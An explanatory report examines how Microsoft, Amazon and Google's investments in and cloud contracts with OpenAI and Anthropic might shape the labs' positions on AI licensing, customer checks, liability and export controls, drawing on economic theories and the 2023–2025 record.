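# Cloud partners' regulatory interests and the policy positions of OpenAI and Anthropic

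## The labs, their cloud partners and the money between them

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes Claude. Both are frontier labs, which means they are among the few companies that develop the most capable models. Training such a model and running it for millions of customers takes more computers than either lab owns, so both rent them, chiefly from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These three are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. They have also invested tens of billions of dollars in the labs and resell the labs' models to their own business customers. A hyperscaler that supplies a lab with both computing power and capital is that lab's partner. The usual pairings are OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google.

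All five companies take public positions on AI law, but they do not all make money in the same way. A rule that costs a lab little can cost its cloud provider a great deal, or the reverse. This raises the suspicion that when a lab supports or opposes a bill, it may be acting partly in the interests of the cloud company that owns a stake in it and runs its computers. Testing that suspicion requires a record of what each lab said and when, and of who was paying whom at the time. Those financial arrangements have changed a good deal since 2023.

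Four kinds of rule matter most. Licensing requires a company to get the government's permission before it trains or releases a powerful model, or runs a data centre for one. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, an idea from banking law, requires a cloud provider to verify who rents its computers and, in some versions, to report suspicious or very large uses. Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm, and a law can place it on a model's developer, its host, the business deploying it or its user. An export control requires a government licence to send chips or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to certain countries, organisations or people, or to give them access to either.

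### What the companies sell

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out computers and storage. Its Bedrock service sells access to AI models from many developers, including Amazon's own Nova family. Amazon also designs an AI chip, Trainium, as an alternative to the Nvidia processors that most of the industry uses. Google also has a cloud business, Google Cloud, as well as its own Gemini models and an AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Microsoft's cloud is Azure. Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models for its AI products for years, but it now trains its own models, named MAI.

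So each hyperscaler competes with the labs it finances. In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that its partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, quotes the passage and notes that Google sells Gemini to many of the same businesses that Anthropic is pursuing. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said the week of the listing that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had feared.

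Their own chips give Amazon and Google a further reason to want the labs as cloud customers. The maker of a new chip needs large customers who will adapt their software to it, and few customers are larger than a frontier lab. Anthropic's 2026 funding announcement, posted on the website of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and the chip company Broadcom. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI has signed up for about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips.

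### The circular exchange

Amazon, for example, has paid about $18 billion so far for a stake in Anthropic. Anthropic has signed a contract to rent Amazon's computers and promised to pay at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses them, so some of Amazon's investment comes back to it as rent. Amazon also offers Claude to its cloud customers, who buy it through their AWS accounts, and keeps a fee on those sales. If Anthropic's value rises, Amazon gains as a shareholder too.

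Critics are partly right to call deals like this circular, but $18 billion would cover only about a sixth of the $110 billion. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. That is risky because the commitments bind Anthropic while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

On top of the rent, OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and more than the company made from Xbox, or from search and advertising.

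### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019, when OpenAI was still a research organisation with little to sell. Microsoft has since invested more than $13 billion, according to heise. In return, it got early and broad access to OpenAI's models, and for years it was almost OpenAI's only cloud provider.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their deal on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its ownership and turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's resulting stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. The stake had been 32.5%, not counting the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds. OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had required OpenAI to offer it new computing contracts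 first.

Much of the rest of that agreement concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most human work. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had. Until then, OpenAI also had to offer its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model) only on Azure, though it could serve US national security customers on any cloud. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

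The October deal thus let OpenAI buy computing power wherever it liked but put much tighter limits on where it could sell its products. Those limits caused trouble within four months. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon under which AWS would offer a new service for AI agents, built on OpenAI's models, through Bedrock. AWS would also be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to run teams of agents. Microsoft considered suing over a possible breach of contract, according to the Financial Times, as cited by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

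Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter by amending their agreement a second time, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. OpenAI may now serve all its products on any cloud. According to Microsoft's text of the amendment, Azure remains the primary cloud and gets new products first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, now up to a total cap and regardless of whether anyone declares AGI. Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI had already struck deals with both AWS and Google Cloud, as Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, so the amendment partly caught up with what OpenAI was already doing.

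Microsoft is still a major shareholder in OpenAI. It held 27% in October 2025, but OpenAI has sold new shares since, so Microsoft's percentage has probably fallen unless it bought some of them.

### Anthropic, Amazon and Google

Anthropic has always had more than one backer. Google was an investor by early 2023, and Amazon invested an initial $1.25 billion that September. Amazon added $2.75 billion in March 2024, and its commitments had reached $8 billion before April 2026, when it promised up to $25 billion more. Of that, $5 billion was due at once and the rest if Anthropic met commercial milestones. As part of the deal, Anthropic agreed to spend on AWS for ten years. By that summer, Amazon had paid in $18 billion of a possible $33 billion.

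Google had paid in about $23 billion by the time of the listing. Its later money also came with conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets under contracts Anthropic disclosed in October. When Anthropic went public, Google bought about $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one. This was partly an advance on money Google was already expected to provide. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) found that the purchase cut the financing Anthropic could still request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion.

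Before Anthropic's listing, outsiders could only estimate Amazon's stake. In June, Fortune (2026) reported estimates in the mid-to-high teens, along with a figure of roughly 14% for Google from court documents. Anthropic's final prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, put the stakes at 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google. At the offer price of $83 a share, those holdings were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion, a paper gain of around $260 billion on the roughly $51 billion the two companies had paid. The shares carry no vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as "primarily strategic business partners".

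Amazon's interest is larger than the 14.6% because it also holds convertible notes, loans it can exchange for shares. Full conversion would take it to 23.6% of the company, but it can convert only while its stake stays at or below 12%, a cap it chose not to waive for the listing.

Anthropic must pay Google at least about $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, or about $16.5 billion a year, and Amazon at least $110 billion over the ten years to April 2036, or $11 billion a year. Google's share is larger even though Anthropic still names AWS as its primary cloud provider and training partner. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion in the version of the filing that Anthropic submitted one week earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

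Neither partner has all or nearly all of Anthropic's business. According to Rijo, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimums Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $276.2 billion, less than a third of that total.

### Crossed ties

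Microsoft would have looked out of place on that list of creditors in 2024. On 18 November 2025, three weeks after OpenAI's recapitalisation, Anthropic (2025) announced that it would buy $30 billion of Azure capacity and that Microsoft and Nvidia would invest in it. *Microsoft and NVIDIA to Invest in Anthropic* (Bowden, 2025) reports that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Claude became the only frontier model on sale at all three big clouds, as Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) noted. A year later the minimum Anthropic owed Microsoft had grown to $44.9 billion, and Microsoft was among the buyers in the private share sale.

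In February 2026 Amazon, an Anthropic investor, also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion to come first and the other $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI in turn expanded its existing $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years, and agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's consumer products, to be used alongside Amazon's Nova models (OpenAI, 2026).

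Lee (2026) reported in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* that Amazon had paid the whole $50 billion by the end of July, for a stake of about 5%. Amazon did not have to pay so soon, because OpenAI had met neither of the conditions, a stock-market listing or a major technical breakthrough, according to the Financial Times account that 张 relays. In the same account, Amazon agreed to pay in full only after the April amendment had cleared the way for AWS to formally supply OpenAI with cloud services. The payment dates in 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese summary of Amazon's quarterly filing, fit this account, with $13.7 billion of the remaining money paid in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after it. Amazon apparently cared more about having OpenAI as a cloud customer than about the milestones.

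The main ties at the end of November 2026 look like this:

| Investor and lab | Paid in | Stake | What the lab has agreed to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | More than $13bn | About 27% (October 2025) | $250bn on Azure, on top of earlier contracts |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $50bn | About 5% | $138bn on AWS |
| Amazon in Anthropic | About $18bn | 14.6% | At least $110bn |
| Google in Anthropic | About $33bn | 13.4% | At least $121.3bn |
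| Microsoft in Anthropic | Up to $5bn pledged in 2025, plus shares bought at the listing | — | At least $44.9bn |

The last column shows the minimum amounts Anthropic owes whatever happens, but for OpenAI it shows the headline contract values that the companies announced. These are a weaker guide to what a lab must pay if its plans change.

Amazon and Microsoft hold equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google holds equity in Anthropic and supplies OpenAI with cloud services, but does not appear among OpenAI's major investors. These overlapping ties make it hard to say which partner, if any, a lab is following on a legal question. If Anthropic and Amazon opposed the same rule, for example, and Google and Microsoft opposed it too, Anthropic's position could not be linked to Amazon in particular. The agreement also would not show that any of the three had influenced Anthropic, which could oppose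 the rule for its own reasons. Cases are more informative when the cloud companies disagree with each other, or when a lab disagrees with every company that has invested in it.

It is reasonable to treat Microsoft as OpenAI's only partner in 2023 and 2024, so comparing their positions in those years is fairly straightforward. The comparison becomes harder from late 2025, and after February 2026 OpenAI has two large investors that compete directly in the cloud business. Anthropic has no similar single-partner period, but Microsoft's investment and the Azure contract date only from November 2025, so Microsoft's earlier positions are a useful comparison. If Anthropic's positions before then were no closer to Amazon's and Google's than to Microsoft's, the Amazon and Google investments probably had little effect on them.

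The hyperscalers also make models. Google sells Gemini, so it would have views on the regulation of frontier models even if it had never bought a share of Anthropic. When Google and Anthropic agree on how the law should treat developers, the fact that both are developers is at least as good an explanation as Google's stake.

The cloud partners also depend on the labs. Lichtenberg puts Amazon's gains on private investments at $62.9 billion for January to September 2026, most of it on Anthropic shares, and Google's parent Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake. A company with that much at stake in a lab has good reason to oppose a law that would hurt the lab. When a lab and its partner hold the same position, outsiders can't easily tell which one adopted the other's unless the record shows who held it first.

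## How a rule can help a cloud company and hurt a lab, or the reverse

A cloud company that owns part of a lab can gain or lose from an AI law in several ways at once. Suppose a new law makes Claude more expensive to build. Amazon's shares in Anthropic would be worth less. The same law might also bring Amazon more cloud customers or drive some away, and it might help or hurt Amazon's own Nova models. Whether Amazon comes out ahead depends on the sum:

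partner's gain = s·ΔV + ΔC + ΔM

The symbol Δ means "the change in". V is the value of the whole lab, and s is the fraction the partner owns. C is the partner's profit from its cloud business, and M is its profit from its own AI models. The lab's gain is ΔV. C and M are totals over all future years, because V already includes the profits that investors expect later. A cloud gain of $1 billion therefore means $1 billion in total, not per year.

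### An example with invented effects

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic at the November 2026 listing. If a rule lowered Anthropic's value by $20 billion, Amazon's stake would lose $2.92 billion. If the rule also earned Amazon's cloud business $1 billion and had no effect on Nova, Amazon would be $1.92 billion worse off and would have the same reason as Anthropic to oppose it. If the cloud gain were $4 billion instead, Amazon would be $1.08 billion better off and should support the rule.

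The result depends heavily on the size of the partner's stake. If Amazon could convert all its notes and own 23.6% of Anthropic, its share of the loss would be $4.72 billion, and the $4 billion cloud gain would no longer cover it. Amazon owns only about 5% of OpenAI, so a $20 billion loss there would cost it about $1 billion, which a fairly small cloud gain could outweigh. A large stake therefore gives the partner less reason to want a rule that hurts the lab, though it may also bring the influence that people worry about.

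Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it would lose $2.68 billion under the same rule. But some customers who gave up Claude would switch to Google's own model, Gemini. If Google made more than $2.68 billion from them, it would gain overall even if its cloud business gained nothing.

A partner earns some of its cloud profit from the lab, so ΔC depends partly on ΔV. According to Lichtenberg, sales of Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% in January to September 2026. The three companies keep a fee on these sales, and the fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. A rule that cut Claude's sales would cut those fees too. The rent is safer because it has a fixed minimum, which a partner would lose only if the rule hurt Anthropic so badly that it could not pay. In most cases, a rule that hurts the lab also hurts its partner,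 and the partner needs a gain from other customers or from its own models to make up for it.

The assumption that a lab cares only about its own value is too simple. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must, as a public benefit corporation, balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's commercial arm is also a public benefit corporation. Either lab might support a costly rule because its leaders think the rule is a good one. Nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate a real bill's effect on them in dollars, so the formula is more useful for working out who gains and who loses than how much.

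### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models when this happens in a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors that accept the going price. When the small firms' costs go up, they sell less at any given price, and the dominant firm can charge more. It profits if the price it can get for its original output rises by more than its own average cost.

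Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a better strategy than predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors fail. The company does not have to lose money first, and it can gain even if no rival goes out of business. It may also spend very little, as in their example of a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

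Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the idea to government rules. They split a competitive market into two groups of firms and asked how far a rule would push up the price. If both groups respond to price changes equally strongly, the answer for a small change is:

rise in price = ΔMC / (1 + εD/εS)

ΔMC is the average increase in the cost of producing one more unit, weighted by each group's share of the market. εD is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and εS is the percentage by which sellers increase output in response to the same rise. A group of firms gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

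Suppose large and small cloud companies each have half the market. A rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit of computing for the large companies and $4 for the small ones, an average of $2.50. With εD at 1 and εS at 4, the price rises by $2. The large companies gain $1 a unit and the small ones lose $2. Now suppose buyers can easily move to foreign clouds that the rule does not cover, so εD is 12. The price then rises by only about 63 cents, so the large companies lose too.

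Much of the cost of a licence is fixed, because a developer pays it once per model, however many customers the model has. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that earlier work on raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it does not raise the price directly. But it matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to enter the market, as Salop and colleagues recognise in a footnote about potential entrants. A licence that cost $50 million would have little effect on OpenAI, but it could keep a start-up out of the market.

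The main objection is that the theory fits too many cases. Ordinary competition also hurts rivals, and Scheffman himself, in a later paper with Richard Higgins, *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, concedes that the theory offers no way to distinguish it from anticompetitive conduct. The paper calls the number of false positives the theory's great weakness. Scheffman had met the problem early on as an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, which alleged that the major oil companies were buying too much crude oil to squeeze independent petrol sellers. His job was to find an economic theory to support the charge, but the basic facts did not fit. The independents were gaining market share, largely because the major companies were selling them more petrol.

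Scheffman and Higgins found little credible evidence that private efforts to raise rivals' costs had been a serious problem, but they wanted regulators to spend more effort on cases where a company misuses a legal or governmental process. So the theory is strongest for conduct like lobbying over AI law. Still, a company's support for a rule that hurts its rivals does not prove a bad motive. Salop and colleagues accept that one regulation can benefit both consumers and the firms that asked for it. They propose a more modest test, which is that if a rule could not plausibly raise both rivals' costs and the company's profits, then raising rivals' costs does not explain the company's support.

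Rivals can also fight back. In *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, Boudreaux argued that the theory neglects this, mainly in the case of supply contracts. If one company tries to buy up a cheap input, its suppliers have a strong reason to tell the other customers and start a bidding war. Likewise, a small cloud company that would lose $2 a unit from an identity-check rule has a good reason to lobby Congress against it.

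### Why a lab might go along with its partner

None of this explains why a lab would listen to its partner. The best-known theory of that kind of pressure is resource dependence, which Pfeffer and Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), building on the sociologist Emerson's account of power between people and groups. As Davis and Cobb summarise it in *Resource Dependence Theory* (2009), A has power over B when A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. B may also have power over A. General Motors needed Fisher Body because few others could supply car bodies in volume, and Fisher needed General Motors because it bought most of them.

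Managers try to reduce this dependence while giving up as little freedom as possible. Their options, from least to most binding, are to add a second supplier, join a trade association or form an alliance, give the supplier a board seat, and merge.

The theory predicts that OpenAI was most reluctant to cross Microsoft in 2023, when it had almost no other cloud provider, and became freer to do so once it could also buy from Amazon and Google. It also predicts that Anthropic, which had two large backers by the end of 2023, was less constrained than OpenAI from the start. Microsoft also came to depend more on OpenAI. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI accounted for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, which gave Microsoft a reason to be careful with OpenAI.

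Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, called the theory "more of an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable empirical research" and blamed this partly on ambiguities in the original model. They distinguished how unequally two companies depend on each other from how much they depend on each other overall. The distinction matters because, as Gulati and Sytch (2007) explain, Casciaro and Piskorski argued that strong joint dependence helps the weaker company overcome a powerful partner's resistance, in their case to a merger.

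The looser version of the theory can easily explain any position a lab takes. If Anthropic agrees with Amazon, the explanation is that Anthropic needs computers, and if it disagrees, the explanation is that Amazon needs Anthropic too. The timing prediction is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. Much of the early evidence concerned whole industries, and Davis and Cobb warn that a pattern across industries may not hold for individual companies.

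### What each company should want

The table gives the positions that the companies' financial interests would lead one to expect.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Lab | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The developer, or the data centre's operator | Mild support if only the largest models need a licence and decisions are quick | Close to the lab's position if it depends on a frontier model; opposed to licences for data centres |
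| Know-your-customer checks | The cloud provider | Neutral or mildly in favour | Opposed to strict checks, open to light ones |
| Liability | Developer, host, deploying business or user | Opposed, and keen for others to share the bill | Opposed, and keen for the developer to pay before the host does |
| Export controls | The seller of the chips or of access to them | In favour | Mildly in favour of limits on chip sales to rival countries; opposed to limits on its foreign data centres and customers |

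**Licensing.** The lab has to apply for the licence, so it pays for the paperwork and suffers any delay. A large lab can spread the cost of the paperwork over its revenue and pass some of it on to customers, and it gains if smaller developers give up. Delay does more harm, because a leading lab loses its lead while a finished model waits for a permit. Google faces the same trade-off with Gemini. In 2023 Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models and had a large financial interest in the company, so its position should have been close to OpenAI's. Amazon has more reason to be wary, since it rents computers to many developers and sells their models through Bedrock, and a licensing rule might put some of them out of business. If the law also requires licences for data centres, the cloud company has to wait for permits itself. A lab short of computing power would probably object too.

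**Know-your-customer checks** are the cloud provider's job. The provider pays for staff and systems and loses customers who would rather not identify themselves. A lab is well known and can easily prove its identity, and its provider would spread the cost of checking over all its customers, so ΔV is close to zero. It might be slightly positive if the checks made it harder for the lab's foreign competitors to rent American machines. Small clouds might suffer more than large ones, as in the invented example with the $1 and $4 costs, but that helps the hyperscalers only if customers cannot move to a cloud the law doesn't cover. Since a lab has so little money at stake, a hard campaign by a lab against these checks would be difficult to explain without reference to its partner.

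Labs and their cloud partners can agree that total liability should be low and still disagree about who should bear it. Suppose a law moves $1 billion of expected damages from the host to the developer. Anthropic loses $1 billion. Amazon saves $1 billion as host and loses $146 million through its Anthropic shares, a net gain of $854 million, less whatever the change costs its own Nova models. Google has less to gain because it would also be liable as the developer of Gemini. If the law lets Anthropic and Amazon decide by contract who pays, they can offset part of the shift by adjusting the price of computing, so the wording of the statute matters less to them. Either way, a developer can pass damages on to its customers only if competing developers face similar costs.

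Export controls that ban the sale of advanced chips to a rival country take little revenue from a lab with few customers there. They also slow the lab's foreign competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. Hyperscalers can benefit in the same ways, since they also buy chips and compete with foreign clouds. But they lose sales when the controls limit how many chips they can install in their own data centres abroad, or cover remote access, where a foreign customer uses the chips over the internet. Those rules affect a lab mainly if it plans to use data centres in the same countries.

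A lab and its cloud partner are therefore likely to disagree most about customer checks and remote access. On liability, they are likely to disagree mainly about who pays.

### Measuring whether positions moved closer

A common scale makes public positions easier to compare. A score of +2 means active support for a rule, such as endorsing a bill or lobbying for it, and +1 means support with conditions. Criticism or a request for major changes scores −1, and active opposition scores −2. A company that declares itself neutral gets 0. A company with no recorded position gets no score, because it may privately support or oppose the rule.

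The gap is the distance between the two scores. Suppose a lab starts at +2 on some rule and its partner at −1, a gap of 3. The gap shrinks to 1 if the lab drops to 0 and the partner stays at −1, or if the lab stays at +2 and the partner rises to +1. Both cases are convergence, but the lab moves towards its partner only in the first.

Four dates cover the main changes in circumstances. In mid-2023, OpenAI depended on Microsoft alone. The Biden administration was ending in late 2024, and by spring 2025 companies had sent the new Trump administration their AI policy proposals. By late 2026, both labs had several cloud suppliers, Anthropic had gone public, and OpenAI had two competing cloud investors, so its score gap must be measured separately for each investor.

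The scores are rough. Someone has to judge whether a lukewarm letter is a +1 or a 0, and the step from −2 to −1 may be larger than the step from 0 to +1. The proposed rules also change, so comparing a company's scores over time is fair only where the proposals are alike. A company that supports a licence for only the most powerful models could oppose a broader licence a year later without changing its mind. Two labs and three partners are also too few cases for statistical analysis.

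### Other reasons for a gap to shrink

A lab and its partner may simply share an interest, as Google and Anthropic do when a law applies to developers. In that case they should agree from early on, and developers with no financial tie to either should take a similar view.

The lab's own growth could have the same effect. A lab with a few hundred employees may not mind a rule that would become expensive once the lab had millions of customers and its own data centres. Its position would then move towards those of large technology companies in general, including those with no stake in the lab. If its position moved only towards its investor's, growth would be a poor explanation.

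A change of government is easier to spot. When a new administration dislikes licensing, a company gains little by continuing to ask for it, whoever owns its shares, so most companies should change their positions within a few months of each other. Spring 2025 is on the list of dates partly for this reason. If a lab changed its position between late 2024 and spring 2025, and companies unconnected to its partner did the same, the change is weak evidence of the partner's influence.

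The partner may also be following the lab. Amazon has a paper gain of more than $140 billion on its Anthropic shares, so it may support Anthropic's position on a bill that matters much more to Anthropic than to Amazon's cloud business. If Anthropic takes a position in March and Amazon adopts it in September, Amazon probably didn't influence Anthropic's position, unless the two had already agreed in private.

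We can learn more from rules on which the companies' interests conflict. Suppose an export control raises a lab's value by $5 billion and costs its partner's cloud business $3 billion. A partner that owns 14.6% of the lab gains $730 million on its shares but is still $2.27 billion worse off. If the lab campaigns for the rule, the partner either did not try to stop it or tried and failed. That is strong evidence that the partner does not control the lab's policy, though the lab might still give way on something the partner cares about more.

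The clearest sign of influence would be a lab acting against its own interest and for its partner's, for example by fighting customer checks that would cost the lab nothing. Support for a costly rule is harder to interpret. Anthropic might support a safety law that lowers its profits because its leaders believe in the law, and Google's gain from the same law would prove little. It would be more suspicious if a lab opposed a rule it had earlier called important for safety, especially if it began doing so soon after a new investment and gave no new reason.

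Influence could also keep a lab silent. A lab that had planned to endorse a bill might say nothing after a call from its largest supplier, leaving no public position to score. Only private evidence could reveal this, such as emails that come out in a lawsuit, a contract clause that restricts public statements or an account from someone involved.

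## Licensing and government approval of powerful models

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee for an agency that would license any AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of any company that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent experts to audit the models.

Nine days later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed the call in a policy paper, *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), and extended it to data centres. Microsoft still relied on OpenAI's models, so a licensing requirement for OpenAI would also have affected Microsoft's business.

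### Microsoft's 2023 scheme

Smith divided the industry into layers and proposed a different rule for each. The top layer is applications, such as a bank's software for deciding who gets a mortgage. He thought existing law mostly covered these, since a bank that discriminates by race breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. He thought regulators would need more AI experts but few new powers.

For the next layer, the models themselves, Smith wanted a new regulator to license only "highly capable" models, a small group at the frontier. He would have first identified these models by the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but becomes a poor guide as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. He wanted to replace this measure fairly soon with a test of what a model can do.

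A developer of such a model would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous or unexpected abilities, and have both its own staff and outsiders test the model before release. The risks it found would determine how widely it could release the model. After release, it would have to keep monitoring the model in use.

The bottom layer is the data centre, whose operator would need its own licence. Approval would depend on the centre's cybersecurity, physical security, safety design and possibly compliance with export controls. Developers could train and run the licensed models only in licensed data centres. Operators might have to report any computing use that looked like a large training run and, in some cases, verify their customers' identities. AI systems that control a power grid or water supply would also have to run in a licensed data centre, so that the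 operator could step in if the software's own safety brake failed.

A cloud company would not normally ask for a licence requirement on its own data centres, but Microsoft had reasons to think one would burden it less than others. It had already built OpenAI a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced chips, so it knew what a secure site involved. The fixed cost of a licence would also have been a smaller share of a large company's revenue. If a licence cost $30 million a year, it would take 0.3% of AI revenue at a cloud business earning $10 billion from AI, compared with 30% at one earning $100 million.

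The scheme would also have hurt developers who publish their models' weights. A university could not legally have run a highly capable open model on its own servers without a licence for its server room. OpenAI and Microsoft sold access to models over the internet, so they would have lost little and might have gained customers.

Smith left room for competitors, writing that developers would have several licensed vendors to choose from and that an AI developer or a power company could build its own data centre and qualify. Amazon and Google would have gained from the same barrier to small clouds, yet neither publicly backed the idea, which is odd if the licence mainly benefited big cloud companies. Microsoft's interest in OpenAI probably explains the proposal better. OpenAI had asked for licences, and Microsoft wrote a version in which cloud companies would help to enforce them.

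In public, then, Microsoft followed OpenAI. The two may have coordinated this, since Smith mentioned that "our colleagues at OpenAI" had important contributions coming on the same topics. But nothing here suggests that Microsoft pushed a reluctant OpenAI into calling for licensing.

Microsoft continued to support licensing through the autumn. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included licensing by an independent oversight body. In his September testimony to their subcommittee, Smith (2023) called the framework a "strong and positive step".

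### Google, Anthropic and Amazon in 2023

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, was collecting comments that spring on how to hold AI companies accountable. In its comment, Google opposed a "Department of AI" and proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, advise the regulators that already oversee institutions such as banks and hospitals. Google had taken the same position in a white paper the week before Microsoft's. Smith quoted Google's paper approvingly, but only on the applications layer, where the two companies agreed.

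In its comment, Anthropic asked for more government oversight than Google had, but less than Altman had. It wanted developers to register large training runs confidentially with the government before starting them, and to let outside experts try to break a model's safeguards before release. Registration would give the government information and perhaps time to react, but developers would not need permission to proceed.

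Anthropic and Google disagreed about how much the government should require of developers, although Google had already invested in Anthropic. Amazon has no recorded position on licensing from that year.

All five companies agreed much more readily to voluntary commitments. In July 2023 they joined Meta and the start-up Inflection in making promises to the White House, which included investing in cybersecurity and labeling AI-generated content. *Meta, Google, and OpenAI promise the White House they’ll develop AI responsibly* pointed out at the time that the companies faced no consequences if they broke these promises. President Biden's executive order that October went further and required developers to share safety test results with the government, according to Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*. Developers did not need the government to approve the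 results. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let a government institute test their models before release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The retreat in 2025

The new Trump administration asked for proposals for an AI Action Plan, and companies submitted them by mid-March 2025. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, compared the proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In that comparison, none of the four asked for licensing or any other prior approval.

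OpenAI now wanted a narrow, voluntary arrangement that would override state laws. Companies would let the government test their models in return for government contracts and warnings about security threats. As Meyer noted, OpenAI and most of its main competitors had already volunteered for such tests under Biden, so OpenAI was asking for benefits in return for something it had earlier promised to do without them.

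Google was open to federal rules for particular uses of AI, as long as they did not make developers responsible for misuse. It also wanted an international norm under which only a company's home government could examine its models in depth. Anthropic asked for NIST and the institute that became CAISI to have strong roles in testing. Microsoft had published only a blog post by Smith about export rules, not its full submission.

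Altman and Smith both testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, almost two years after Altman had asked for licences. Altman now said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He wanted one federal framework with a "light touch", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Smith did not renew his 2023 request for licences, but he does not seem to have attacked the idea as Altman did. His written testimony dealt with electricity supply and building permits, according to The Star's *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025). At the hearing he concentrated on the rules for exporting American technology. When the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, suggested that Congress block state regulation for ten years, Smith gave measured support to "giving the country time".

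Cruz, the committee's chairman, told the witnesses that "standards is a code word for regulation", as Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reported. He was suspicious even of technical standards, so it would have been hard to ask his committee for licensing. The change of government is therefore a good explanation for the reversal.

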